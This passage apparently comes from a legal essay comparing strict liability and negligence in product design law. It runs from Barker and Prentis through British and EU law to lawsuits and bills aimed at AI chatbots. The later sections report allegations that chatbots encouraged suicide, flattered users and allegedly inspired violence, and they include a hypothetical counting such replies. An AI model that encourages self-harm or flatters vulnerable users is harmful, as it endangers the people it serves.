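The dispute about outriggers shows why the court allowed this weighing. Examining the loader alone can't settle whether it should have had outriggers, so someone has to compare it with one that has them. Tobriner also discussed a car whose fuel tank had exploded in a collision. Moving the tank might have prevented that explosion but made more common kinds of accident worse.

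An association of trial lawyers objected that any such balancing would bring negligence back. Tobriner answered that the victim no longer had to prove the outcome of the balancing, and that balancing was unavoidable for many designs. He also insisted that the jury was judging the product, not the manufacturer's conduct. A manufacturer that had taken every reasonable precaution would still lose if the jury concluded, with hindsight, that the design was unsafe.

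### The same sum under two names

Rothstein and Coleman mention a lawnmower sold without a safety guard, which makes it cheaper, lighter and easier to steer. Suppose that one in every 5,000 of these mowers injures someone during its working life, that a guard would reduce this to one in 20,000, and that the average injury costs $90,000. Suppose also that the guard costs $8 per mower and makes the mower clumsier, which buyers would pay $2 to avoid.

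In Hand's formula for negligence, the burden B of the precaution is $10 per mower. The expected loss that the guard prevents is

(1/5,000 − 1/20,000) × $90,000 = $13.50

Since $10 is less than $13.50, leaving off the guard is negligent.

Under the risk-utility test, the jury asks whether the benefits of the design without a guard outweigh its avoidable risks. The benefits are a lower price and easier handling, together worth $10. The avoidable risks are the injuries a guard would have prevented, valued at $13.50, so the design is defective. If buyers disliked the guard enough to pay $7 to avoid it, the benefits would be worth $15 and the maker would win under both tests.

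In a case about careless design, the Supreme Court of California described reasonable care as a balance between the likelihood and gravity of the harm and the burden of an effective precaution. Tobriner's list of factors for judging whether a design is defective includes the same considerations in more detail.

Now suppose that one mower in 100,000 leaves the factory with a hidden crack in the bolt that holds the blade, and that the blade comes off and causes a $90,000 injury. The maker could have X-rayed every bolt for $3 per mower. The expected loss per mower was only

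$90,000 / 100,000 = $0.90

so the maker acted reasonably in not doing so, and under negligence the victim would recover nothing. Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the bolt did not match the maker's own specifications and that this caused the injury. The cost of X-rays never comes up.

Courts continued to judge manufacturing flaws by outcome, largely because they could compare the product with the maker's plan. The Third Restatement, published in 1998, illustrates this strict rule with a champagne bottle that explodes because of weak glass and cuts the buyer's face. The glassmaker, the bottler and the shop are all liable, even though they all took reasonable care. Comparing a product with its plan can't reveal a defect in the design itself, because a mower designed without a guard matches its plan.

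Rothstein and Coleman report the usual reasons for this strictness. It encourages firms to invest more in safety than a fault rule does, since firms can often escape liability under a fault rule. It also makes prices reflect the harm that flaws cause, and neither side has to argue about whether the firm was careless. These reasons could support strict liability for designs too, but a finding that a design is defective threatens far more of a company's business. In a run of 100,000 mowers, the cracked bolt injures one person, while the missing guard leads to fifteen injuries, and the maker could face a claim for each.

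### Michigan drops the label

The Supreme Court of Michigan decided that the two tests were the same and that courts should admit it. John Prentis, a foreman at a car dealership, was using a walk-behind forklift with a low battery when a power surge made him lose his footing, and he fell and broke his hip. His experts argued that the forklift should have had a seat or platform for the operator. The trial judge told the jury to decide whether the maker had used reasonable care in its design, and refused to add a separate instruction on implied warranty, a theory that generally looks at the product's fitness regardless of the maker's care. The jury found no defect.

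Boyle (1984), in *Prentis v. Yale Manufacturing Co*, upheld that refusal. Boyle treated the risk-utility test as a detailed version of Hand's formula and called California's distinction between judging the product and judging the conduct "nothing more than semantic". Boyle reasoned that a product's design results from decisions, so a jury that finds the risks too high is finding fault with a decision. Michigan would therefore use a "pure negligence, risk-utility test" in design cases against manufacturers.

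Boyle gave four arguments for preferring fault:

1. Companies make design choices deliberately and leave records of them, so injured people can obtain the evidence they need.

2. A fault rule rewards careful makers with fewer claims and lower insurance premiums, and so encourages safer designs.

3. A verdict against a design condemns the whole product line and may deprive the public of a product, so it should require stronger proof.

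4. It is fairer if careful makers and their customers do not pay for the negligence of others.

The argument about incentives is weaker than it looks, because a maker that can pay for the harm has reason to buy the same precautions under full strict liability as under negligence. The same was true of the software filter considered earlier. The rules differ on who bears the cost of the injuries that still happen with the guard, which averages $4.50 per mower.

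The argument about records is also weaker for some newer products. It assumes that a plaintiff with access to documents and experts can reconstruct the design choice, which is easier for a forklift without a seat than for a product whose makers do not fully understand its behaviour. The concern for whole product lines is harder to dismiss, because one jury can effectively decide what thousands of other people may buy.

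Boyle limited the decision to its facts and accepted that warranty and negligence generally remain separate theories. The decision was still an open choice with stated reasons, so it is poor evidence of a change that nobody intended. But Boyle's main reason was that juries in design cases were already judging the manufacturer's decision, whatever the judge called the test. If so, the test had already changed in practice, less visibly, before this decision.

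### The alternative that the victim must prove

Twerski and Henderson, who drafted the Third Restatement's volume on product liability, agreed that courts had already been using a fault test for thirty years while calling it strict liability. Under their section 2(b), a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks and leaving out that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe".

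The drafters put Hand's formula into plain words but avoided the word "negligence" because they knew that many judges were attached to the language of strict liability and might reject the whole project without it. In a footnote they admitted that they did not want to be remembered as "the guys who tried to kill strict products liability". A court could therefore adopt section 2(b) and still tell manufacturers that they were strictly liable. The wording of a legal test, even when carefully chosen, is evidently a poor guide to what decides a case.

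Section 2(b) also removed much of what had made *Barker* stricter than negligence. The injured person, not the maker, now has to prove how the alternatives compare, and only foreseeable risks count. The remaining difference from negligence is the claim that the jury is judging a product. In a model jury instruction, the New Jersey Courts quote a scholar who frames the basic question as whether the manufacturer's failure to adopt the proposed feature was "on balance, right or wrong". That question seems to be about the manufacturer's decision as well as the product.

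Critics reacted fiercely. Bradley's *Alternative Approaches to Alternative Design* (2014), a law firm's review of the dispute, quotes Frank Vandall, who thought the requirement "contravenes the foundational policies of products liability law". Another critic, Patrick Lavelle, accused the drafters of being aligned with special interest groups. Critics also objected that injured people would need expensive experts to show that a safer design was feasible.

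Ten years later Twerski and Henderson surveyed the states and concluded that their test had prevailed. They counted 25 states whose opinions fairly clearly supported section 2(b) and only five that said they used consumer expectations alone (Kansas, Maryland, Nebraska, Oklahoma and Wisconsin). The law was unclear in six more. They were assessing the success of their own work, so their count deserves some caution, especially where they discounted what a court had said. In Connecticut, for example, the supreme court had expressly refused to require an alternative design. Twerski and Henderson replied that they could find no reported Connecticut case since then in which a plaintiff had reached the jury without one, except where the product had simply malfunctioned.

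Their reading of Illinois is more persuasive. In *Mikolajczyk v. Ford Motor Co* (2008), a drunk driver hit a man's car from behind. The man's seat gave way, and he suffered a severe brain injury when his head struck the back seat. His widow wanted the jury to consider only whether the seat had met a consumer's expectations. Ford argued that a yielding seat was safer overall and might have protected the passenger behind. The Supreme Court of Illinois declined to adopt section 2(b), but it made consumer expectations one factor in a broader balance of risk and utility. In most contested cases, then, a manufacturer could bring risk and utility into the test by offering evidence about them.

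A true outcome test for designs would make manufacturers pay for all the harm their products cause. Twerski and Henderson say no American court has seriously considered such a rule. They argue that without the requirement of a defect, courts could not sort out causes, since almost any product contributes to some accident. They also argue that users who expected full compensation would take less care, and that insurers would then struggle to cover the losses.

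This history could mean either that courts turned an outcome test for designs into an effort test, or that they never had an outcome test for designs and only gradually noticed. The second reading fits what courts did, since even *Greenman* relied on evidence of better fastenings. But section 402A covered every product and excluded care as a defence, and *Barker* explicitly applied strict liability to designs. The stated rule was therefore stricter than the one courts applied, mainly because courts had to define a bad design by comparing it with a reasonable one.

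### Where strict liability for designs still bites

The test still differs from negligence in some ways, most clearly when the maker had no reason to know of a danger. Suppose that when the maker sold its mowers, the best research suggested that a guard would prevent only one injury per 20,000 mowers, while the true figure was three. The guard then seemed to save $4.50 for a burden of $10, so leaving it off was not negligent. A jury that uses what is known at trial would count $13.50 and find the design defective. The legal scholars John Wade and Page Keeton both proposed tests of this kind. Wade would ask whether a maker that had known of the danger would have been negligent in selling the product, while Keeton would weigh the risks and benefits as they appear at trial.

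A hindsight test of this sort is partly an outcome test, because even reasonable ignorance does not excuse the maker. Rothstein and Coleman reject the common charge that strict liability with a cost-benefit test is just negligence, and propose five standards that keep the balancing but require more than reasonable care. Their proposals show that a legislature or court could build a stricter test. In practice, according to Twerski and Henderson, most American courts do not hold sellers responsible for information that was unavailable at the time of sale, and the minority that do still weigh risk against utility.

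Consumer expectations can make a larger difference. In *Bresnahan v. Chrysler Corp* (1995), a driver said that an airbag had injured her when it inflated in a low-speed collision. A California appeal court let a jury decide her claim by what consumers expect of an airbag, and held that evidence about how well airbags protect people in general was irrelevant. This was a demanding outcome test for a design. But four years later, in *Pruitt v. General Motors Corp*, another California appeal court considered similar facts and agreed with the trial judge that consumer expectations were the wrong test. When a product is technically complex, courts often say that ordinary people have no definite expectations of it, and tell the jury to weigh its risks and benefits instead.

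The consumer test does not always help victims either. Because it judges a product by its performance, it can protect a maker that could cheaply have made the product safer. In the Maryland case *Halliday v. Sturm, Ruger & Co* (2002), a three-year-old boy found his father's pistol under a mattress, loaded it and fatally shot himself. His family proposed several designs that would have made the gun harder for a small child to fire. The court refused to weigh them because the gun had worked as an ordinary buyer would expect.

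Finally, some designs fail at their own purpose. If a car's steering fails as the buyer drives out of the dealership, no balance of costs and benefits can justify it, and the victim does not have to propose a better steering system. Section 3 of the Third Restatement lets a jury infer a defect from such a failure. As with manufacturing flaws, the product is judged against its intended function, whatever precautions were reasonable.

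### Infected blood and artificial hips in Britain

British law started from a different definition. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented a 1985 European directive, calls a product defective if its safety is not what "persons generally are entitled to expect", taking all the circumstances into account. The victim does not have to prove fault. Much therefore depends on whether "all the circumstances" include how hard it would have been to make the product safer.

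In the first major test, 114 people sued over hepatitis C from blood transfusions and blood products, according to Legal Guide's *Product Liability II*. The blood authorities argued that they had to supply hospitals and had no alternative. All England Law Reports' *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001) reports that the High Court held that avoidability was not a relevant circumstance, even for a product that was just as its maker intended. The authorities also invoked the directive's defence for risks that science could not have discovered. CMS's *The Hepatitis C case* explains that this defence failed because they knew that blood might carry the infection, even though they could not detect it in individual bags.

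This is a strong counterexample to the claim of drift. The court found public bodies liable for supplying an essential product and rejected the defence that the risk was unavoidable. The government chose not to seek leave to appeal, saying that it did not want to prolong the claimants' uncertainty (Hansard, 2001). However, an infected bag of blood resembles a mower with a cracked bolt, because it differs from the clean product the supplier meant to provide. American courts are also strictest about such flaws.

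The ruling soon proved hard to apply to ordinary designs. In *Bogle v McDonald's Restaurants* (2002), people scalded by hot drinks sued the restaurant chain. The judge agreed that avoidability was irrelevant, but reasoned that customers want their tea and coffee hot and do not expect precautions that would prevent this. In effect, he decided that avoiding the danger was not worth depriving customers of hot drinks.

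In *Wilkes v DePuy International* (2016), the High Court rejected much of the earlier framework. The steel stem of the claimant's artificial hip had broken three years after the operation. The maker had received 26 reports of broken stems out of nearly 133,000 sold, or about one in 5,000. The judge, Hickinbottom, reasoned that no effective implant is free of risk, so a court can judge its safety only in relation to its benefits. The ease and cost of reducing a risk may therefore matter too. An ordinary car, for instance, is not defective merely for lacking bulletproof glass. Compliance with official safety standards is evidence in the maker's favour, though not a complete defence. On this approach, he found that the stem was not defective.

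Hickinbottom warned courts not to shift their attention from the product to the maker's conduct. But the ease and cost of avoiding a risk are the burden in Hand's formula, so much of the evidence will be the same as in a negligence case. A flexible list of circumstances also makes results harder to predict. *One Step Forward and Two Steps Back in Product Liability* (2017) criticizes *Wilkes* for giving little guidance on when a product is defective.

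The next large case was *Gee v DePuy International* (2018), about metal-on-metal artificial hips. The judge, Andrews, considered avoidability, risk-benefit and cost together when discussing which circumstances were legally relevant. According to Mondaq's *England Wales High Court Judgment in Metal on Metal Hip Group Litigation*, Andrews also agreed with the flexible approach in *Wilkes*. But the claimants lost on the product's results, because they could not prove that these hips were materially more likely than a comparable product to fail within ten years.

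The UK Supreme Court also looked at failure rates in *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics* (2022), a Scottish appeal about another metal-on-metal hip. The claimant pointed to surgeons' concerns and to the product's withdrawal from the market. He lost because the statistics did not show that the hip performed worse than the alternatives.

British judges have thus allowed evidence about what was reasonable without always making it decisive. In *Gee* and *Hastings* the deciding standard was how often the product failed compared with similar products. This is an outcome test, but an artificial hip that fails no more often than its rivals can pass it even if the whole industry could do better. The claimants also needed years of reliable data about many patients, which a new product does not have.

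### The European Union's new directive

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 directive for products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI systems. A product is still defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and now also if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. Courts must still consider all the circumstances, which now include a product's ability to keep learning after its release and its effects on other products connected to it.

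The directive does not say whether a court should ask how cheaply the maker could have avoided the danger, so judges could follow the reasoning of either the blood case or *Wilkes*. The reference to safety law may also help either side. A breach of a mandatory requirement will support the victim's claim, while a maker that has complied will offer its compliance as evidence that its product was safe enough.

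The new rules on proof favour victims more clearly. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case, and must presume a defect if the company does not comply. The court must also presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may have to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Like the shifted burden in *Barker*, they determine who loses when the evidence is unclear but do not change what counts as a defect.

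A maker can still escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. Member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances. The defence depends on whether the defect was discoverable, not on how hard the company looked. Even a company that searched diligently is liable if it missed a defect that existing science could have revealed. The defence can also protect a company that never searched, provided nobody could have found the defect.

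## Lawsuits and product liability bills aimed at AI systems

The European directive explicitly covers software, but American courts still have to decide whether an AI model is a product. This matters because strict liability for defects applies to products. According to Sharkey's *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a California court explained that people judge whether a service is defective by what is reasonable in the circumstances. If a chatbot is a service, someone it injures will usually have to prove negligence.

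Someone who sues an AI developer in the United States can bring four main claims. All of them require the plaintiff to prove that the model caused the harm, which is hard when the harm is a suicide or another person's crime.

| Claim | What else the claimant must prove | Role of the developer's care |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty of care and did not take reasonable care | Decides the case |
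| Design defect | The model is a product and its design is defective | Enters through the comparison with a safer design, unless the jury asks only what consumers expect |
| Failure to warn | The developer did not give a reasonable warning | Largely decides the case, even when the claim is called strict |
| Breach of express warranty | The model did not do what the developer promised | None |

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

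Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, over the death of her son. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida ruled on the company's motion to dismiss. When ruling on such a motion, a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

The company argued that its app was a service, but the court let the strict liability claim for a design defect go ahead. According to *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026), the court treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects were the app's default settings, reinforcement loops and lack of safeguards (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026, *USA Trends and Developments*). Defects in a chatbot are difficult to separate from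 its expressions. A missing age check is plainly part of the app's design, but a habit of flattering users comes from training and reaches them only as words.

The company's care became relevant through the other claims. The court found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care because, by her account, the company knew of the app's risks and released it anyway. It also let her proceed with claims for failure to warn, negligence based on violation of a statute, and unjust enrichment.

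McWaters and Stubblefield read the ruling as a decision that the app was a product, whereas Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats that question as open. The second reading is safer, since a court can revise a ruling on the pleadings once there is evidence. The case settled before the court decided whether the app was defective or the company careless.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the other ChatGPT cases

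Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. The first four claims in their *First Amended Complaint* are strict liability for the design and for failure to warn, and negligence on the same two grounds. Their case for a defect relies on consumer expectations, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). On that theory, the Raines have to show that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI's precautions are not a defense to that theory, but they are the main issue in the negligence claims.

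In February 2026 the court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, the National Law Review reported. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI has argued in its filings that ChatGPT is a service. McWaters and Stubblefield see the group's official title, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", as a sign that judges are receptive to product claims, but the title does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. The cases are still pending, and there has been no finding of negligence or defect in Raine.

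In a separate Florida suit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Both arguments concern what a careful company would have known and done.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that the company made unfounded claims of safety. California followed in November with a suit that also calls the company a public nuisance (KSBY, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). A charge of unfounded safety claims depends on whether what a company said matches what its product does, so in principle it could succeed against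 a company that had tried hard. But the eight states also accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next without enough testing, which is a complaint about effort.

### What the social media juries decided

The closest thing to a verdict on a chatbot comes from social media trials, where claimants also blame software design for harm to young people, citing features such as endless scrolling, push notifications and weak parental controls.

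Two courts in California classified these features differently in 2023. The federal court considered each one separately and found some similar enough to tangible goods to support product liability claims. The state court in Los Angeles held in *Social Media Cases* (2023) that the platforms were not products, but it let the negligence claims proceed.

On 25 March 2026, the first Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who had used them since childhood. It did not find a product defect. It awarded $6 million, and the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, as ABC News reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

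A New Mexico jury had found against Meta one day earlier (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The state had sued under its unfair trade practices law, so the verdict did not establish negligence or a defect. In October, Meta settled with another teenager mid-trial, so the jury gave no verdict against it (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026).

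The Los Angeles jury judged the company's conduct because the judge had removed the product claims more than two years before the verdict. An effort test can therefore replace an outcome test at the start of a case, when a judge decides whether the thing that caused the harm is a product. The same could happen in the Raines' case if the San Francisco court accepts that ChatGPT is a service.

### Why a harmful reply fits neither kind of defect

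Even if a model is a product, it is unclear what kind of defect a harmful reply would be. A manufacturing flaw is a departure from the maker's plan in one unit, such as a cracked bolt in a mower. But a chatbot's users generally share the same model, which can give a good answer one day and a dangerous one the next without any error in how it was copied.

Design defect claims fit AI badly for a different reason. A mower's designer chose to leave off the guard, but nobody at an AI company chose the sentence that a chatbot wrote to a suicidal user. It came from training on vast amounts of data, and Choi notes a broad consensus that such failures are hard to diagnose in terms people can understand. To propose a safer design, the claimant may have to show that different training would have prevented this reply without making many others worse.

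Many scholars conclude from this opacity that victims will rarely be able to prove negligence or a defect, and that commercial suppliers of AI should therefore pay for all the harm it causes. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, rejects that reasoning as biased towards strict liability. He has in mind a narrower form of strict liability that applies only when a product malfunctions, but it is difficult to say what counts as a malfunction.

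The Third Restatement treats a malfunction as a departure from what the maker evidently intended. This definition works for an airbag, which is meant to inflate when sensors detect certain physical conditions. If it inflates as specified and still injures someone, it has not malfunctioned. But the maker of an AI safeguard usually specifies the safe result itself, such as "filter harmful content", so every harm that gets through counts as a malfunction.

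Suppose two companies run chatbots, and users mention suicide in a million conversations a year with each. The first company trains its model never to encourage self-harm, but the model still encourages it in 100 of those conversations. The second company sets no such goal, and its model encourages self-harm in 5,000. Under the Restatement's definition, the first company's 100 failures are all malfunctions because they depart from its plan, and it is strictly liable for any injuries that result. The second company's 5,000 replies don't depart from any plan, so its victims must prove that the design was defective. The company with the far safer model therefore faces the stricter rule, a result Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax".

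He proposes returning to what he considers the original meaning of strict liability in the 1965 Restatement. The jury would ask whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers expect. Consumers who have been adequately warned do not expect a safeguard to work every time, so the 100 failures might not count as malfunctions, but the 5,000 probably would.

This would still be an outcome test, because the jury would judge the product's performance and not the company's precautions. But a company could lower expectations by issuing warnings, and courts normally judge whether a warning is adequate by asking whether the company took reasonable care. Ordinary people may also have no settled idea of how often a chatbot's safeguards should fail, so courts might return to weighing risks and benefits, as they do with other complex products.

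### The case for judging care

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for liability, partly because strict liability ignores benefits that a developer creates but cannot charge for. Suppose a model is worth $3 billion a year to society, including $1 billion in profit for the developer, and causes $1.5 billion of harm a year even when the developer takes reasonable care. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $500 million a year and withdraw the model, although society is $1.5 billion a year better off with it. Under negligence, the model would stay on the market.

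The argument depends on the size of those outside benefits. If the model were worth only $1.2 billion to society and the developer's profit were the same, the developer would keep it on the market under a negligence rule, even though it did $300 million more harm than good.

Ramakrishnan also objects that product liability leaves gaps. It developed around goods sold to consumers, so it fits poorly when a company uses a model internally or gives it away. Negligence applies in all these situations.

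Ramakrishnan would nonetheless make negligence stricter in two ways. The duty of care would cover financial and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer, and the malfunction doctrine described earlier would let a claimant reach the jury with only the model's behaviour as evidence. He and Geistfeld would thus both open a case on similar facts, which show that a model fell clearly short of the safety people expect. Geistfeld would treat that failure as enough to establish liability, while Ramakrishnan would treat it as evidence of carelessness that the developer can try to rebut with its record of precautions.

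Choi's support for a standard of care is more conditional. Writing in 2024, he favoured strict liability for the time being, because society did not yet depend on AI and would lose little if liability discouraged some companies from supplying it. Once society does depend on AI, he would have courts apply one of two standards. They would require ordinary reasonable care where experts agree on how to do something, and the customary care standard used for doctors where experts do not agree, as may be true of choosing a learning algorithm or selecting training data. Choi expects the customary care standard to matter less for AI than for conventional software, because he thinks deep learning methods are likely to become more uniform.

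Scholars also disagree about whether liability leads developers to learn more or less about the risks of their systems. Sharkey argues that product liability pushes companies to discover risks, as it pushes drug makers to keep monitoring their drugs after approval. Ramakrishnan fears that developers will avoid investigating and disclosing dangers because the findings could be used against them in court. The drug example doesn't settle this, because federal law also requires American drug makers to update their warnings when evidence of a serious hazard appears. Both scholars want regulation before release as well as lawsuits afterwards.

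### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, S. 2937, in September 2025. It would let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue AI developers in federal court. Section 101 contains four grounds of liability.

| Ground | What the claimant must prove, besides harm | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| 101(a)(1), design | Lack of reasonable care and, normally, a reasonable alternative design | Effort |
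| 101(a)(2), warnings | Lack of reasonable care, and a risk that the developer knew of or should have foreseen | Effort |
| 101(a)(3), express warranty | The product did not match the developer's promise | Outcome |
| 101(a)(4), strict liability | A "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" in foreseeable use or misuse | Outcome as worded |

The fourth ground for liability, section 101(d), copies language from 1965 and makes the developer liable even if it "exercised all possible care". But the bill does not define an unreasonably dangerous condition. American courts have already interpreted those words as requiring a comparison of risks and benefits, and they could easily do so again.

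Section 101(b) adds to the uncertainty. It requires proof of a reasonable alternative design when a claimant says that a bad design made the product "unreasonably dangerous", and it cites subsection (a)(1) for such claims. But subsection (a)(1) is the ground based on reasonable care, while "unreasonably dangerous" is the language of the fourth ground, strict liability. Read literally, the requirement does not apply to strict liability claims, so a victim could avoid it by using the fourth ground. A developer would answer that the requirement is pointless unless it covers every design claim. If that argument succeeded, the fourth ground would be an effort test in most disputes about how a model behaves.

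The requirement is controversial. Sharkey calls it especially demanding and says it has not been widely adopted, which is hard to reconcile with Twerski and Henderson's count of 25 states that have adopted it. Either way, the bill would put into federal law a burden that many states do not impose.

The bill softens this burden in three ways:

- The claimant need not propose an alternative if the design is "manifestly unreasonable".

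- A jury may infer a defect from an incident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, unless other causes were solely responsible. This could help the family of someone whom a chatbot urged to die, though courts have little experience of what ordinarily causes such replies.

- A product that breaks an applicable safety law counts as defective with respect to the risks that law addresses. Compliance is only evidence in the developer's favour.

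The definitions address how to classify a model's replies. "Design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so a developer could not argue that a harmful behavior was never part of its design. But "design" also includes testing and auditing, which are things a developer does, so even a claim that is supposed to concern the product would involve evidence about the developer's diligence.

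The rules on warnings in section 101(c) test effort throughout. An adequate warning is one that a reasonably prudent person would have given. A developer need not warn of obvious risks, but the court must presume that a risk is not obvious to a user under 18.

Under section 102, a deployer, meaning anyone who uses or operates the system, is liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or causes the harm by intentionally misusing it. Section 201 makes contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. Section 302 lets victims claim from the deployer when the developer is insolvent or out of reach, which helps if the deployer has money. Section 304 lets states keep or pass stronger protections. The remaining provisions give victims four years to sue after discovering the harm, require foreign developers to appoint an American agent, and apply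 the act to new lawsuits over injuries that predate it.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, has drafted a bill for state legislatures, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. It covers highly capable general models and begins by removing defences. Under section 4, a frontier model is a product even if a company delivers it as a service, which would rule out the argument OpenAI is making in San Francisco. A harmful output is attributed to the model whether or not anyone foresaw it, and the developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

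Section 5 treats the developer as the manufacturer unless it proves that someone else's substantial alteration caused the harm. Under section 6, developers, distributors and deployers who helped cause the harm are jointly liable, so a victim can recover the full amount from any of them. Contracts that shift the developer's liability to its customers are void, and complying with regulations or industry practice is not enough to escape liability.

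So far the bill points towards judging results. But the claimant still has to prove a defect, and section 7 leaves the definition to each state's existing law, supplemented by three groups of factors that a court must consider:

- whether the model gave people a genuine capacity to understand and override it, so that someone could have prevented the harm

- whether the companies involved maintained "reasonable safety and security protocols"

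- whether the developer's testing before release was reasonable in scope, rigour and independence

The first group of factors concerns the model and how people operate it. The other two concern the companies' conduct, but they help decide whether the model is defective. A developer with thorough tests and protocols can offer them as evidence that its model was sound, while one with poor tests may lose even if better testing would have found no problems. In a state that judges designs by consumer expectations, the new factors would add evidence of effort to a legal test that had excluded it. Claims for failure to warn also depend on what the company knew or should have known.

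Section 7 also requires developers to keep records of their tests, incidents and shutdown controls for at least six years. If a developer cannot produce them, the court may assume the worst about the factor they concern. This helps victims, who otherwise could not find out what happened inside the company, but it also makes the developer's records central evidence about its model.

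## AI safety laws that attach penalties to catastrophic incidents

Product liability suits usually concern one victim or one kind of injury. Since 2024, legislators have also worked on laws for much larger disasters, such as an attack with a biological weapon built with a model's help. The AI safety laws that California, New York and the European Union have passed do not make a developer pay simply because such a disaster happens. California came close to making harm a condition of its penalties in a 2024 bill, SB 1047. Letters and amendments from that summer show how the bill's standard changed.

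### Anthropic's letter on SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and carry out a safety and security protocol, a plan for preventing "critical harms" such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. As the bill stood in July 2024, a developer's tests had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a catastrophe. If the tests fell short of that standard, the state could sue for large penalties, even if the model had harmed nobody.

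Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models, wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that month to ask for changes. Its main objection was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. The company had spent months drafting its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. Regulators with less experience could easily require the wrong things. It therefore asked legislators to focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes".

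In its details, the proposal was an effort test, though it sounds like an outcome test. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its protocol fell short of best practices or relevant standards and the shortfall materially contributed to the disaster. The quality of the protocol would help decide whether the developer had exercised "reasonable care". A developer with an excellent protocol would therefore have a good defence regardless of how many people had died.

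Anthropic also argued that developers should investigate catastrophic misuse of their models and take reasonable measures against it, even though somebody else commits the crime. Its reason was that a developer can in principle train a model to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack, whereas a laptop manufacturer could not realistically stop a terrorist from using its product to plan one.

According to the letter, waiting for harm before imposing penalties would let developers use their specialised knowledge instead of following static rules. It would also let people who doubt the danger skip precautions at their own risk. Strict liability usually has these advantages, but a standard of care provides them only in part. A developer that already meets the industry's best practice gains little legal protection by inventing a better safeguard.

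Under the proposal, a judge would also struggle to apply best practices to a catastrophe in 2025 if they were too unsettled for a regulator to enforce in 2024. Anthropic expected best practices to emerge as companies published and revised their protocols, and they plausibly would have by the time of a disaster several years later. Even then, the judge would know that the protocol had failed, and Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment suggests that knowing this makes a reasonable precaution look inadequate.

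### The amendments of August 2024

Wiener accepted many of these suggestions. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the state could now seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill, because models can behave in unexpected ways and developers cannot foresee every harm.

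"Reasonable assurance" required enough evidence to justify confidence that the model would not cause a catastrophe. It was not a pure outcome test, since it did not demand certainty, but it concerned the model, whereas "reasonable care" concerns the developer's conduct. If a company runs every test that a careful developer would run and the results still do not show whether the model is safe, the company lacks reasonable assurance but may well have taken reasonable care.

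The amended bill would have required courts to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how well the developer had investigated risks, and how the protocol compared with those of other developers of similarly powerful models. Industry practice would therefore have been important evidence, but not conclusive.

The effect of the two amendments is easiest to see by comparing four developers. For simplicity, assume that only the careful ones could give reasonable assurance.

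| Developer | Bill before the amendments | Bill after the amendments | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, no catastrophe | No penalty | No penalty | Pays nothing |
| Careless, no catastrophe | Penalty | No penalty, unless the risk is imminent | Pays nothing |
| Careful, catastrophe | No penalty | No penalty | Pays for the harm |
| Careless, catastrophe | Penalty | Penalty | Pays for the harm |

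Under the amended bill, a developer normally pays a penalty only if it was careless and harm followed. Before the amendments, a developer could break the rule whether or not a catastrophe occurred. Strict liability would hold a developer responsible for harm even if it had been careful.

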